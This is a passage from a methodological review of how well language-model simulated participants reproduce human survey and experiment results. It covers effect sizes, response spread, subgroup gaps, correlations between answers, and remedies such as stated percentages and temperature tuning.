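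With fewer than about 135 people per condition, the standard error alone uses up the test's whole margin, so even a prediction that matched the human effect exactly would fail. Some of the 68 contrasts that both predictions failed may have had groups this small. The prediction of zero cannot rank treatments, which is the task GPT-4 did best on.

### Scenario experiments in psychology and management

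Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, applied the method to experiments from leading psychology and management journals in which participants read about a situation and say how they would react. The first version tested GPT-4 on 154 experiments, with 618 main effects and 138 interactions. The June 2025 revision covers 156 experiments and adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, both released in 2024.

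A main effect is a treatment's average effect. An interaction is a difference between effects, such as when a headline worries Republicans more than Democrats. The three models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions. Rates were lower for studies on race, gender and ethics.

From arithmetic alone, we would expect larger errors in interactions than in treatment effects. As Hou and Wang derive, the error in a treatment effect is the difference between the errors in two averages, so errors that are the same in both conditions cancel. An interaction involves four averages, and if their errors are independent and typically of size e, the error in a treatment effect is about 1.4e and the error in an interaction is 2e.

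The simulated effect sizes, measured by Fisher's z, were about two to three times the human ones. Fisher's z is a transformed correlation between condition and answer, and like d it mixes the difference in means with the spread. If the simulated answers had between a third and a half of the human spread, effects would be inflated by that much even if the means matched exactly. Cui and colleagues point out that the simulated confidence intervals were narrower, which suggests that low spread is part of the explanation, but Fisher's z alone is not enough to determine how much of the inflation it accounts for. Hou and Wang found that GPT-4's effects exceeded the human ones in 68.4% of scenario replications, a higher share than in the survey experiments.

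The most worrying result is that the models produced a significant effect in 68% to 83% of the experiments in which people showed none. This is nearly the rate at which they reproduced real main effects. A researcher who runs a new scenario through such a model and gets p < 0.05 has therefore learned very little about whether people would show a significant effect, since the model produces one about three times in four either way. The comparison is a little unfair, because a replication must also match the direction of the human effect, and some of the human null results were probably missed effects in small samples. But missed effects would have to be extremely common to explain a rate of 68% or more.

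Low spread makes such false positives more likely. Suppose a treatment has no effect on people, and a model's average answers happen to differ by 0.1 between conditions of 100 simulated participants each. With a human standard deviation of 1.5, t is 0.47, which is far from significant. With a simulated standard deviation of 0.3, t is 2.36 and p is about 0.02.

### Newer models, and studies with the human answers on file

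The models discussed so far all date from 2024 or earlier. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all from late 2026, on 15 scenario experiments from psychology and management journals. They mainly wanted to evaluate Chiron, a model they had trained on questionnaires, personal writing and 63 other experiments. Chiron's training data included artificial groups of respondents whose answers matched the published means, standard deviations and effects.

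Ye and colleagues compared Cohen's d for 25 effects from eight of the studies. On average, Chiron's d was off by 0.224, and the three general models' were off by 1.254 to 3.895. Even the smallest of the general models' errors exceeds 0.8, which already counts as a large effect. They also found that the general models' answers varied too little within each condition and that the models turned null effects into significant ones, as Cui and colleagues had found with older models.

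If the real d is 0.5 and the model gets the difference between the means exactly right, an error of 1.254 requires a spread ratio of 0.29, and an error of 3.895 requires 0.11. A few cases can also dominate the average error, because d has no upper limit as the spread approaches zero. One effect with a simulated d of 50 would add about 2 to the average error over 25 effects. The errors therefore show that d from these models is useless as it stands, but not that the models are worse than GPT-4 at predicting how far the average answer moves.

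Chiron's simulated effects had the right direction in 90.5% of the 42 cases that Ye and colleagues checked. But its average error in Cohen's d was 0.224, which is larger than a conventional small effect (0.2), so even a model trained for this purpose could miss a small effect entirely.

To tell whether a model's answers have too little spread or the wrong average, researchers need the human answers, or at least the mean and standard deviation for every condition. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao could make this distinction because they had the human data for their nine operations-management experiments. The models reproduced the outcome of most of the hypothesis tests, but their distributions were far from the human ones. This can happen because nearly constant answers pass such a test easily, as long as their averages differ in the expected direction. Hoq and Weninger could also separate the two causes,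 because they recorded how many points the ratings moved.

Online experiments on real behaviour provide an example of error in the opposite direction. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes a test on thousands of comparisons between versions of a news headline, measured by the share of readers who clicked. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, predicted a typical user's click-through rate for each version. The predicted effects were 39% as large as the real ones. The model gave one rate per headline, with no simulated spread, so this is purely an error in the means.

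It also shows that no single correction works for every experiment. Multiplying predicted effects by 0.56, the correction suggested by the survey experiments, would have put Spotify's predicted effects at about 22% of their true size.

### Results the model may have read

A language model's training data may include the article that reports an experiment, so the model could produce the right effect without predicting it. Ashokkumar and colleagues therefore checked studies that had not been published or posted publicly when GPT-4's training data ended. For these studies, the correlation between predicted and real effects remained high.

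This is good evidence that GPT-4 was not simply recalling results. It may still have been trained on earlier experiments on the same subject, which is a legitimate basis for a forecast, though a less useful one when the treatment is truly new. Models from late 2026 could have been trained on most of the archive, so the same 70 experiments can no longer test them cleanly. The 15 experiments that Ye and colleagues kept out of Chiron's special training have a similar weakness, because they come from articles in established journals that the underlying language models may have been trained on.

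The errors are some evidence that the models Cui and colleagues tested were not reciting published findings, because recitation would have kept null results null much more often. Knowing the result also does not always help a simulation. *Bias Cascade* (2026) finds that models' simulated participants fail to reproduce the outcomes of a social simulation that the models themselves predict. Giving the models historical material about the classic studies lowered the replication score slightly, from about 0.45 to 0.41. Feeding a model's own prediction back to it raised the score to 0.52, a gain that could be due to chance.

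Another way to look for memorised results is to change the experiment. Li and Ji rewrote three of the climate messages in their 62-country study to argue the opposite. A model that had only memorised the published effect would give the same estimate for both versions. But reversing the message about scientific consensus lowered GPT-4o-mini's estimated effect on climate beliefs by 4.49 points on a 100-point scale, and on support for climate policy by 3.71 points. For the third outcome, taking action for the environment, the changes followed no pattern. Removing the message's persuasive force raised the estimated effect by 3.46 points, when a model responding to the argument should have lowered it.

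The cleanest test uses results that no model could have read. Moon and colleagues' noodle experiment met this condition, as does any experiment whose data a researcher has collected but not yet posted. A researcher with several such studies can estimate a model's calibration slope for their own field. That slope will be more relevant than 0.56, though a handful of studies will give only a rough estimate.

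### Whether good effect predictions make distributions unnecessary

Experimenters care about treatment effects, and GPT-4's predictions of 469 of them had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. If a model can predict effects this well with badly shaped response distributions, whether the distributions matter depends on what the researcher wants to do with the predictions.

The objection is largely right when the goal is to rank treatments. A researcher with twenty possible messages and money to test five needs to know which are likely to work best. Multiplying every effect by two leaves the order unchanged, and the spread of answers does not matter if the ranking uses differences in scale points. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), which tests GPT-4o on experiments with groups, likewise finds the clearest evidence for the direction of effects, even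 though the model's answers have the wrong spread.

The spread of simulated answers matters again when messages are ranked by d or by p-value. If one message moves the simulated average by 0.3 with a spread of 1.5, and another moves it by 0.2 with a spread of 0.5, the first has the larger effect in points but the second has twice the d (0.4 against 0.2). If a model happens to concentrate its answers more for some messages than for others, those messages will rank higher for no good reason.

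A correlation does not measure the size of effects, and GPT-4's unadjusted predictions of size did worse than predicting no effect. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) also finds that, in a behavioural trial, synthetic participants from a retrained model did not provide the size of the treatment effect.

If a researcher plans a study using simulated effects that are 1.8 times too large, a calculation for 80% power will recommend about 31% of the participants needed, and the study will have about a 35% chance of detecting the effect. These figures assume the researcher takes the spread of responses from human data. Using the simulated spread as well would make the recommended sample even smaller.

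**Judging significance.** A t-test depends on the number of participants as well as the means and the spread, and a researcher can simulate any number of participants. In the earlier example, where the treatment has no real effect but the simulation produces a stray difference of 0.1, even a model with the full human spread of 1.5 would reach significance with 2,000 simulated people per condition (t = 2.1). A significant result from a simulation shows that the model's responses to the two texts differ, which can nearly always be detected with enough simulated participants.

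A simulation whose answers look human can still get the treatment effects wrong. Li and Ji chose among prompts as a researcher without experimental results would have to, by comparing only how closely the models' answers matched those of people in the control group. The best prompt by this measure included examples of answers from similar respondents, and it gave the lowest individual error in all three models. But it made the estimated treatment effects less accurate in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For environmental action, Claude 3 Haiku's error in the effect rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

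A prompt that made the models reason from values to beliefs to behaviour reduced the error in the treatment effect in 8 of the 9 combinations, to an average of 5.4 to 5.8 points. Its results for individual accuracy were mixed, so a researcher looking at accuracy could easily have overlooked it. Across countries, the correlation between individual error and error in the treatment effect was only 0.10.

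Li and Ji measured the match mainly by individual accuracy, which rewards answers that vary too little, so their result doesn't directly show that a better match between distributions would fail in the same way. They also found a fault that checking one outcome at a time would miss. Among people, the correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was 0.11. Among simulated participants it was 0.39 with the ordinary prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values, as if anyone who believed in climate change also acted on it. A model that simulates people this way will predict that a persuasive message changes behaviour whenever it changes beliefs.

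## Checking that the variation belongs to the right people

Li and Ji found that their simulated participants linked belief in climate change to action far more tightly than people do, but they could see this only by comparing answers to two questions. Checking one outcome at a time misses the difference, and so does comparing everyone in a condition at once, because neither takes account of who gave which answer. Regressions with personal traits, interactions and scales built from several questions all depend on that information.

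### One distribution, four different regressions

In another version of the headline experiment, 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans read the headline, and the researcher wants to know whether Republicans worry less about the economy. Overall, 50 people answer 2, 100 answer 4 and 50 answer 6. Three simulations reproduce those totals exactly.

| | Democrats answering 2, 4, 6 | Republicans answering 2, 4, 6 | Coefficient for Republicans | t | Variance explained by party |
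|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20, 50, 30 | 30, 50, 20 | −0.4 | −2.0 | 2% |
| Reversed simulation | 30, 50, 20 | 20, 50, 30 | +0.4 | 2.0 | 2% |
| Exaggerated simulation | 0, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 0 | −2.0 | −14.1 | 50% |
| Simulation that ignores party | 25, 50, 25 | 25, 50, 25 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The coefficient comes from regressing the answers on party, and with two groups it equals the Republican mean minus the Democratic mean. Every row has a mean of 4 and a spread of about 1.4, and the Wasserstein distance between any two rows is zero. Yet a researcher would conclude from the reversed simulation that Republicans worry more than Democrats, and from the exaggerated one that the parties are two points apart.

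The exaggerated simulation has two faults that cancel out in the overall spread. With two groups of equal size,

variance of all answers = (gap between group means / 2)² + variance within groups

The total variance is 0.2² + 1.96 = 2 for people and 1² + 1 = 2 for the exaggerated simulation. The overall spread ratio is therefore 1, even though the model makes Democrats too similar to one another and too different from Republicans. The spread ratio within each party is about 0.71. Suchecki and Florès's figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the same pattern.

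**Interactions.** Suppose both parties give the same distribution of answers without the headline, and the headline raises Democrats' worry by 0.6 points and leaves Republicans' unchanged. A model that raises Republicans' worry by 0.6 instead matches the human pooled distribution in each condition, and the average effect of 0.3. But the interaction, the effect on Republicans minus the effect on Democrats, is −0.6 for people and +0.6 for the model. Interactions are also harder to estimate from human data. With 200 people per condition, half from each party, and a standard deviation of 1.5 within each party, the standard error is 0.15 for the average effect and 0.30 for the interaction. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the average effect therefore takes about four times as many people, which makes it harder to interpret the low replication rates that Cui and colleagues found for interactions.

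**Scales.** Psychologists often average several questions into one score. The variance of the average of k questions, each with variance σ² and with the same correlation r between every pair, is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The average of five questions, each with a standard deviation of 1.5, has a standard deviation of 0.90 if people's answers to the questions correlate at 0.2. If a model matches the distribution of answers to each question but its answers correlate at 0.6, the standard deviation of the average is 1.24. A treatment that raises every answer by 0.3 points then has a d of 0.33 for people and 0.24 for the model. Too much correlation between questions therefore shrinks d, whereas too little spread on single questions inflates it. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of a scale's internal consistency, would be 0.56 for people and 0.88 for the model, so a researcher testing a new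 questionnaire on simulated participants would mistake a poor scale for a good one.

### Exaggerated differences between groups

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling institute, published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a report comparing high-quality polls of real people with synthetic surveys of digital twins built from profile information about respondents. Aaron Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude that such surveys estimate the public mood poorly, and that errors are especially likely for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. They add in the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

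Exaggerated differences between groups and near-unanimous answers within them can come from the same error. Suppose a sample has 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, and 60% of the Democrats and 40% of the Republicans agree with a statement, but a model puts the shares at 95% and 5%. Half of the sample agrees in both cases, so the overall distribution is identical. Within each party, though, the standard deviation falls from 0.49 to 0.22. The gap between the parties grows from 20 points to 90, and the t-statistic for that gap is about ten times too large.

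If a model makes nearly everyone in both parties agree with a statement, the difference between the parties disappears and the overall share of agreement will be wrong. Comparing pooled distributions would catch the error in the overall share.

The Pew Research Center's conclusion is consistent with other researchers' studies, which it had summarised in a question-and-answer page in May 2026. In those studies, the AI estimates stereotyped groups, understated disagreement and represented Republican views less well than Democratic ones.

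Verasight, a polling firm, has published four studies of synthetic samples. It sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the results, although it says it tried to build the strongest synthetic poll it could for the fourth study. Morris and Leff (2026) report in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* that the firm's first study came within four percentage points of the human results on frequently asked political questions, but errors for subgroups averaged about 10 points. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports subgroup errors of up to 30 points, with average errors of about 15 points for Hispanic and Black respondents. The firm concludes that synthetic samples can recover overall partisan opinion on a narrow set of prominent political questions and fail on almost everything else.

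Errors about small groups are easy to overlook. If a model is 15 points off for a group that makes up an eighth of the sample and right for everyone else, the overall result is off by less than two points, but the regression coefficient for membership of that group is off by 15. In an experiment, the estimated treatment effect is correct if the model makes the same error under both conditions, but comparisons between that group and others are still wrong.

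### Opinions that fit together too well

Errors about groups also distort the correlations between answers to different questions. In the exaggerated simulation, party explains half of the variance in worry about the economy. If it also explained half of the variance in answers to a second question, and nothing else linked the two, the answers would correlate at 0.5. Among the people in that example, party explains 2% of the variance in worry. If it explained 2% for the second question too, the correlation would be 0.02.

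*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, by Bang, Kim and Min, measured this in three American surveys. It builds on a well-known finding in political science that most people form opinions issue by issue, and only the politically engaged hold views that line up with an ideology. Bang, Kim and Min gave three 2026 models each respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, then compared the simulated answers with the real ones. In one survey, 622 people recruited online had answered 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. The table shows the simulated results for that survey as a multiple of the human ones, so 1 is a match. The last column shows how far the same ratio differs from 1 when two groups of real people are compared, across all three surveys.

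| | Qwen 3.8 (27 billion parameters) | Gemma 4 (26 billion) | GPT-6.1 Sol | Two human samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between answers on unrelated topics | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 | 0.98–1.08 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 | 0.98–1.09 |
| Spread within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 1.00–1.04 |
| Share of variance that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 | 1.01–1.20 |

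The gap and the share give a rough estimate of the overall spread, because the variance between parties grows with the square of the gap. Dividing the squared gap ratio by the share ratio gives the ratio of the overall variances. The square root of that is the overall spread ratio, which is about 1.03 for Qwen, 0.85 for Gemma and 0.81 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A researcher who checked only the overall spread would find nothing wrong with Qwen, although its simulated parties were almost twice as far apart as the real ones.

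GPT-6.1 Sol was the strongest model but had the worst result on every row. This may be partly because it answered all 14 questions for a persona in a single reply, so it could make each answer consistent with the earlier ones. For the two open models, Bang and colleagues instead read the answer probabilities directly.

Other researchers have found the same kind of error. Chidichimo and colleagues (2026), cited by Bang and colleagues, describe models as answering "too consistently". Bang and colleagues also cite Shi and Haupt (2026), whose simulated philosophers gave answers that correlated too strongly across questions, even after further training. Williams and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce the correlations in the World Values Survey with either persona prompts or fine-tuning. Ma and Powell (2025), however, found that models predict associations between pairs of attitudes fairly well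 across the whole population.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, made the broadest comparison, with 28 models and 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. One of their measures is the share of variance explained by the first principal component, the single dimension that best summarises all the answers. If every pair of questions has correlation r, that share is

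(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

For 52 questions, the share is about 12% when r is 0.1 and about 31% when r is 0.3. The higher the share, the more nearly a single position on one scale, such as left to right, summarizes a respondent's opinions.

### Random noise and stable differences

Matching the human distribution of answers to each question does little to correct the exaggerated correlations between unrelated topics. When Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated answers this way, the correlation fell only from 1.73 to 1.54 times the human level for Qwen, and from 2.80 to 2.43 times for Gemma. They then matched the distributions separately within Democrats, independents and Republicans. This necessarily removed the exaggerated gap between parties, but the correlations were still wrong.

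To measure the error in the simulated correlations, they took the difference between the simulated and human correlation for every pair of questions, squared the differences, added them up and took the square root. Fourteen questions make 91 pairs, and two human samples differed by 1.10 on this score, a typical difference of about 0.12 per pair. After matching within parties, Qwen scored 1.65 (0.17 per pair) and Gemma 2.64 (0.28 per pair).

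Researchers often try to loosen up simulated answers with a higher temperature, an instruction to be diverse, or a longer backstory. These lower the correlations, but mostly by making each answer more random. If two questions are equally reliable,

observed correlation = correlation between stable opinions × reliability

where reliability is the correlation between a person's answers to the same question on two occasions. A model whose stable opinions correlate at 0.6, twice the human figure, can therefore reach the right correlation of 0.3 by answering so erratically that its reliability is 0.5.

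The survey of 622 people shows the effect on reliability, since most of them answered again ten days later. On Qwen, the personas treated with these remedies had 33% to 59% of human reliability. People's answers crossed the scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases, compared with 14.9% to 18.1% for the simulated participants. In an experiment that measures the same people before and after a treatment, this switching would look like people changing their minds. It would also lower the correlation between each person's two answers, and so increase the spread of the changes, which the test depends on.

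Bang and colleagues' own method gives each persona lasting quirks. Alongside the usual profile, the software draws three things at random:

- how closely the person follows politics (25% high, 35% middling, 40% low)
- how much the person cares about six values, such as tradition and security
- whether the person's views on each topic are more liberal or more conservative than those of people with similar politics

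Simulated people who follow politics closely never depart from their party's line, and those who rarely follow it often do. The persona text states these departures, so they are the same each time the model answers. Bang and colleagues then sharpen the model's answer probabilities to make its answers more consistent, and adjust the results to match published figures for the whole population and for each party.

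On Qwen, this method gave a correlation error of 1.68 at 95% of human reliability. The plain persona had nearly the same error, 1.65, but only 52% of human reliability. When the researchers sharpened it to 94%, its error rose to 2.54. With every persona type at 90% of human reliability, the method had the lowest error in all six combinations of survey and open model. Replacing the quirks with hobbies and daily routines raised the error on Qwen to 2.10, so a longer prompt does not explain the gain.

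The method still left errors larger than those between two human samples, and it did not transfer fully to GPT-6.1 Sol. With the adjustment to party figures, a simple instruction to hold mixed views did better on that model (1.91 against 2.22), because GPT-6.1 Sol applied each quirk uniformly to every question on a topic. The method also needs real survey results for each party, which somebody testing a new question doesn't have. All three surveys were about American politics.

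Another test used an experiment in which people read news stories that framed federal spending in different ways. On the topic of the story, the average effect in people was 0.10 human standard deviations. It was 0.64 for Qwen's plain personas and 0.39 to 0.48 for those with quirks. Bang and colleagues divided every effect by the human standard deviation, so the excess is an error in how far the averages moved. Quirks, which are stable differences between personas, removed only part of it.

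### Three kinds of match from a small pilot

*Beyond the Mean*, a study listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, turns the distinctions above into a three-part test. The starting point is a survey on COVID-19 misinformation and a small pilot sample of human answers, and the question is how well a language model can then recover the wider population. The study measures

- marginal fidelity, whether the distribution of answers across respondents is similar
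- structural fidelity, whether predictors such as age or party relate to the outcomes as they do among people
- individual fidelity, whether summaries of each respondent's answers agree

The reversed simulation in the table of Democrats and Republicans would get a perfect marginal score but fail the structural test. If people's answers were instead shuffled within each party, marginal fidelity and the party coefficient would stay perfect, but individual fidelity would collapse. The shuffled simulation would be good enough for an experimenter who wants to know whether a headline affects the parties differently, but not for one who plans to add age to the regression, because the shuffle breaks the link between age and answers within each party.

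Structural fidelity fills a gap in the three levels that Ahn and colleagues describe, which go straight from the overall distribution to each person's answers. Most analyses of experiments need something in between. They depend less on the ability to predict a person's reaction to a particular question, which Ahn and colleagues found to be so weak.

*Beyond the Mean* compares prompting, a statistical correction based on the pilot answers, and further training on the pilot answers. One version of further training did best on nearly all the measures. It adds a small set of trainable parameters to the model and a classifier that chooses among the permitted answers.

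One of its findings appears to contradict Bang and colleagues. In the COVID-19 survey, predictors and outcomes were too weakly linked in the models' answers, while party explained too much in the political surveys. Both could be true of the same model. Party is the trait with the best-known stereotypes, and a model that relies heavily on it has less variation left for traits whose effects are less familiar. Whatever the cause, a researcher can't correct a model's answers by shrinking every coefficient by the same factor, because the errors may run in both directions.

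### Checks to run

All of these checks need human answers with the traits attached, from a pilot or from an earlier study with similar questions.

For every subgroup the analysis mentions, the researcher should compare the mean, the spread ratio and the Wasserstein distance under each condition. The gap between subgroups and the spread within them should be in separate columns, because each can hide the other, as the exaggerated simulation shows. These comparisons are less reliable for small subgroups. A group of 25 people has a resampling floor about 2.8 times as high as a group of 200, and if its standard deviation is 1.5 points, the standard error of its mean is 0.3 points, so an error of half a point could easily be chance.

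**Regression coefficients side by side.** The researcher should run the planned regression, with its interactions, on both sets of answers and compare each pair of coefficients:

z = (simulated b − human b) / √(simulated SE² + human SE²)

For the exaggerated simulation this is −1.6 / 0.24, or about −6.5, and for the reversed one 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.8. A value above 2 or below −2 is hard to attribute to chance. The exaggerated simulation would have passed a check of only sign and significance, since its coefficient is negative and significant like the human one, but it is five times as large. Bisbee and colleagues would have missed the many wrong coefficients in their simulated data if they hadn't compared coefficients, because ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo's broad averages looked similar to those of the human survey.

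A small z is weaker evidence of a match than a large z is of a mismatch, because a pilot with few people has large standard errors, so almost any simulation will pass. The human confidence interval shows how large an error the pilot could have missed.

Correlations between questions matter for scales, paired measurements and any claim that one attitude goes with another. The researcher should calculate the correlation for every pair of questions in both the human and the simulated answers, first overall and then within each party or other major group. If the simulated correlations are too high overall but about right within parties, the cause is an exaggerated gap between parties. If they are too high within parties as well, the model is also making individuals too consistent.

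Splitting the human sample in half gives the benchmark. With 155 people in each half, two weak correlations typically differ by about 0.11 by chance alone, close to the 0.12 per pair that Bang and colleagues found between their human samples.

Then the researcher should ask the same personas the same questions a second time. If the correlations look right but the answers change too often, that is a sign that noise is hiding the problem.

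## Getting a realistic spread out of a model

When a simulation fails these checks, the easiest remedy is to ask the question differently. Changing the settings that turn the model's probabilities into answers takes a little more effort, and training the model on human answers takes the most.

### Asking for answers or for percentages

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared three ways to get a distribution of answers from a model. One is to read the probabilities the model assigns to the answer tokens. Another is to have the model write 30 answers in a row, as if 30 members of a group had replied. The third is to ask the model what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

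The first test of all three methods used a biased coin. The prompt gave the probability of heads, so the model did not have to estimate it. The token probabilities were still far from the given odds, while the written sequences and the stated percentages came close.

Next they tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on real opinions. The questions came from American polls, surveys in many countries, and new ratings by 346 people of how likely they were to read various books. The prompt named a group, such as Democrats, and the score was the total variation distance between the model's answers and that group's real answers (lower is better).

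| Method | GPT-4 | Anthropic's Opus | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.550 | no figure | 0.495 | 0.455 |
| Token probabilities, temperature adjusted | 0.273 | no figure | 0.469 | 0.296 |
| 30 answers in a row | 0.278 | 0.325 | 0.328 | 0.318 |
| Stated percentages | 0.229 | 0.226 | 0.244 | 0.291 |

The raw token probabilities did worse than a uniform guess, which scored 0.363. Many earlier researchers had measured alignment by token probabilities, which made the models look worse than they were.

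Every model matched the human distribution more closely when it stated percentages than when it wrote out a sequence of answers. Error was between 9% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 44% (Opus) larger for the sequences, and Meister and colleagues conclude that models can describe a distribution better than they can draw from it. Some of the difference is sampling noise, because even 30 draws from the true human distribution would have an error of 0.115. If the two errors are independent and combine in the usual way, noise alone would raise GPT-3.5 Turbo's error from 0.291 for percentages to about 0.313, close to the 0.318 measured for its sequences. It would raise Opus's error only from 0.226 to about 0.254, so sampling noise doesn't explain most of Opus's gap.

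A prompt can also include real data. Meister and colleagues gave the models a group's actual answers to the five most similar questions, which reduced the error for every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without these examples, the models greatly overestimated how likely Democrats were to read books. They put 25% of Democrats in the "very likely to read" category, compared with 12% in the real data, and 13% in "very unlikely", compared with 33%. A researcher who has an earlier survey of the same population can add such examples with very little extra work.

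Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. One prompt asked each persona for a single answer, and another asked for a probability for every option. They pooled the answers to each question and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human distribution. On American social attitudes, the divergence was 0.056 to 0.090 with single answers and 0.011 to 0.023 with stated probabilities. On values in 63 countries, the divergence for the three larger models was 0.27 to 0.38 with single answers and 0.037 to 0.046 with stated probabilities. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, gave unusable output 85% of the time when asked for probabilities on the international questions.

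The language models still predicted individuals' answers poorly. Even with stated probabilities, none beat a lookup table of each demographic group's most common answer. On the American questions, the best language model was right 58.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% for a logistic regression on the same demographic facts.

With both prompts, the models also exaggerated how much a person's group matters. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variance in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the models' answers. Asking for probabilities did not reliably reduce the exaggeration. For Sonnet on the American questions, the share of variance that a trait explained was too high by a median of 8 percentage points with single answers and 10 points with stated probabilities.

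Such errors matter if a researcher wants to know which group holds a view most strongly. Chen and colleagues found that the models got that group wrong in 50% to 72% of cases.

### Turning percentages into participants

A t-test needs a mean and a spread for each condition, and stated percentages provide both. Meister and colleagues recommend using an ordinary random number generator, instead of the model, to draw answers according to those percentages. If the model estimates that 30% of people like a given persona would answer 4, the generator picks 4 for that persona with a 30% probability.

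A researcher can also skip the draws and calculate each condition's mean and variance from the percentages. As before, the total variance is the variance between persona averages plus the average variance within a persona.

Suppose the model gives half of the personas a 30% chance of answering 1, 40% of answering 3 and 30% of answering 5, and gives the other half the same percentages for 3, 5 and 7. The two means are 3 and 5, and both variances are 2.4. The overall mean is 4 and the overall variance is 1 + 2.4 = 3.4, so the standard deviation is 1.84. If the model had given only its most likely answer for each persona, 3 or 5, the standard deviation would have been 1.0 and t would have been 1.84 times as large.

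Separate draws work for an experiment in which each person answers one question once. They are a problem when the same people answer twice, because only the persona connects its two draws. In the example, the correlation between two draws is the share of variance between personas, 1 / 3.4, or about 0.29. If the correlation among real people were 0.5, the spread of the changes between answers would be about 19% too large. A researcher could instead ask the model for percentages for every pair of answers, but on a seven-point scale that takes 49 numbers for each persona.

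In *Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models under Domain Shift*, Pham, Qu and colleagues report that stated percentages are also often miscalibrated when the culture or subject changes. They criticise the alternatives too, because small changes in the wording or format of the options can shift token probabilities, and repeated sampling takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to the prompt.

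### Temperature and sampling settings

Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied but also changes their average. Suppose a model answers only 4 or 5, and the probability of 5 is 10% without a headline and 90% with one.

| Temperature | Share answering 5, no headline | Share answering 5, headline | Treatment effect | Spread | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.67 |
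| 2 | 25% | 75% | 0.50 | 0.43 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 37% | 63% | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

Raising the temperature widens the spread of a model's answers but shrinks the treatment effect, because a high temperature pulls every distribution towards equal probabilities. The shrinkage can help when a model exaggerates effects, as GPT-4 did in the survey experiments, but its size depends on the temperature, not on how people respond.

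Temperature also cannot change the order of answers by probability. If a model assigns the lowest probability to the neutral option for a persona, that option stays the least likely at any temperature. Higher temperatures can therefore widen a distribution that has the right shape, but they can't correct a wrong shape.

Zhang and colleagues tested how far these settings can go on nine experiments in operations management. They ran a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters at nine temperatures from 0.5 to 4.0. They combined the temperatures with three rules that stop the model from choosing very unlikely tokens:

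- top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens
- top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p
- min-p drops every token whose probability is below a given fraction of the most likely token's probability

The 144 combinations took more than four million model calls and over 1,000 hours of computing on graphics cards.

Higher temperatures generally brought the answers closer to the human distribution. In the experiment with the high-profit product, the model's orders spread out as the temperature rose. But above 1.5 the model often failed to return a usable number, even with three attempts at each question. Zhang and colleagues excluded the failed runs, so the remaining answers were a selected set.

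The best settings cut the Wasserstein distance by 12% to 76% for this model, depending on the experiment, and by 4% to 51% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen. In most experiments, the tuned 32-billion-parameter model matched or beat GPT-4 and a Qwen more than twice its size, both at their default settings.

Zhang and colleagues needed the human answers to find the best settings. They searched for the combination with the smallest distance to the human data and then reported that distance, which makes the gains look larger than they would be in a new experiment. They compare their gains favourably with the 38% to 54% that Suh and colleagues achieved by training on survey answers, but Suh and colleagues tested their model on questions it had not seen in training.

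The best temperature also varied between experiments. In an experiment on supply contracts, the 32-billion-parameter model matched the larger Qwen at 3.0, but in an auction experiment it needed 3.5 or 4.0. A researcher with no human data cannot know which value to use. OpenAI limits temperature to 2, which rules out all of these values.

### Reasoning before answering

Developers often improve a model's performance on difficult problems by having it write out its reasoning first. For simulated participants, the four tests disagree.

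In the noodle experiment, reasoning made the answers worse. Averaged over all of Moon and colleagues' models, conditions and outcomes, the Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.264 when the model answered directly, 0.286 when it reasoned freely first, and 0.290 when its reasoning had to follow a set structure. The correlation with the human pattern across conditions also fell, from 0.759 to 0.722 and 0.692. Moon and colleagues suggest that writing a justification commits the model to one answer, but they did not test this. The format of the persona mattered more than the reasoning. A persona in JSON, which labels each trait, gave a divergence of 0.237, against 0.283 for the same facts in ordinary sentences.

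Zhang and colleagues added a sentence to their prompts telling Llama 3.3 to explain its reasoning before answering. This reduced the distance in some experiments and increased it in others. When it helped, it mainly moved the average and seldom corrected the spread.

In one experiment, participants ran a shop and chose how much stock to order, paying either with their own money or with money that customers had paid in advance. With reasoning, the model's average orders moved closer to the human ones, from 9.20 to 9.96 items with their own money and from 7.93 to 9.51 with customers' money. The treatment effect, the difference between the two payment schemes, shrank from 1.26 to 0.45.

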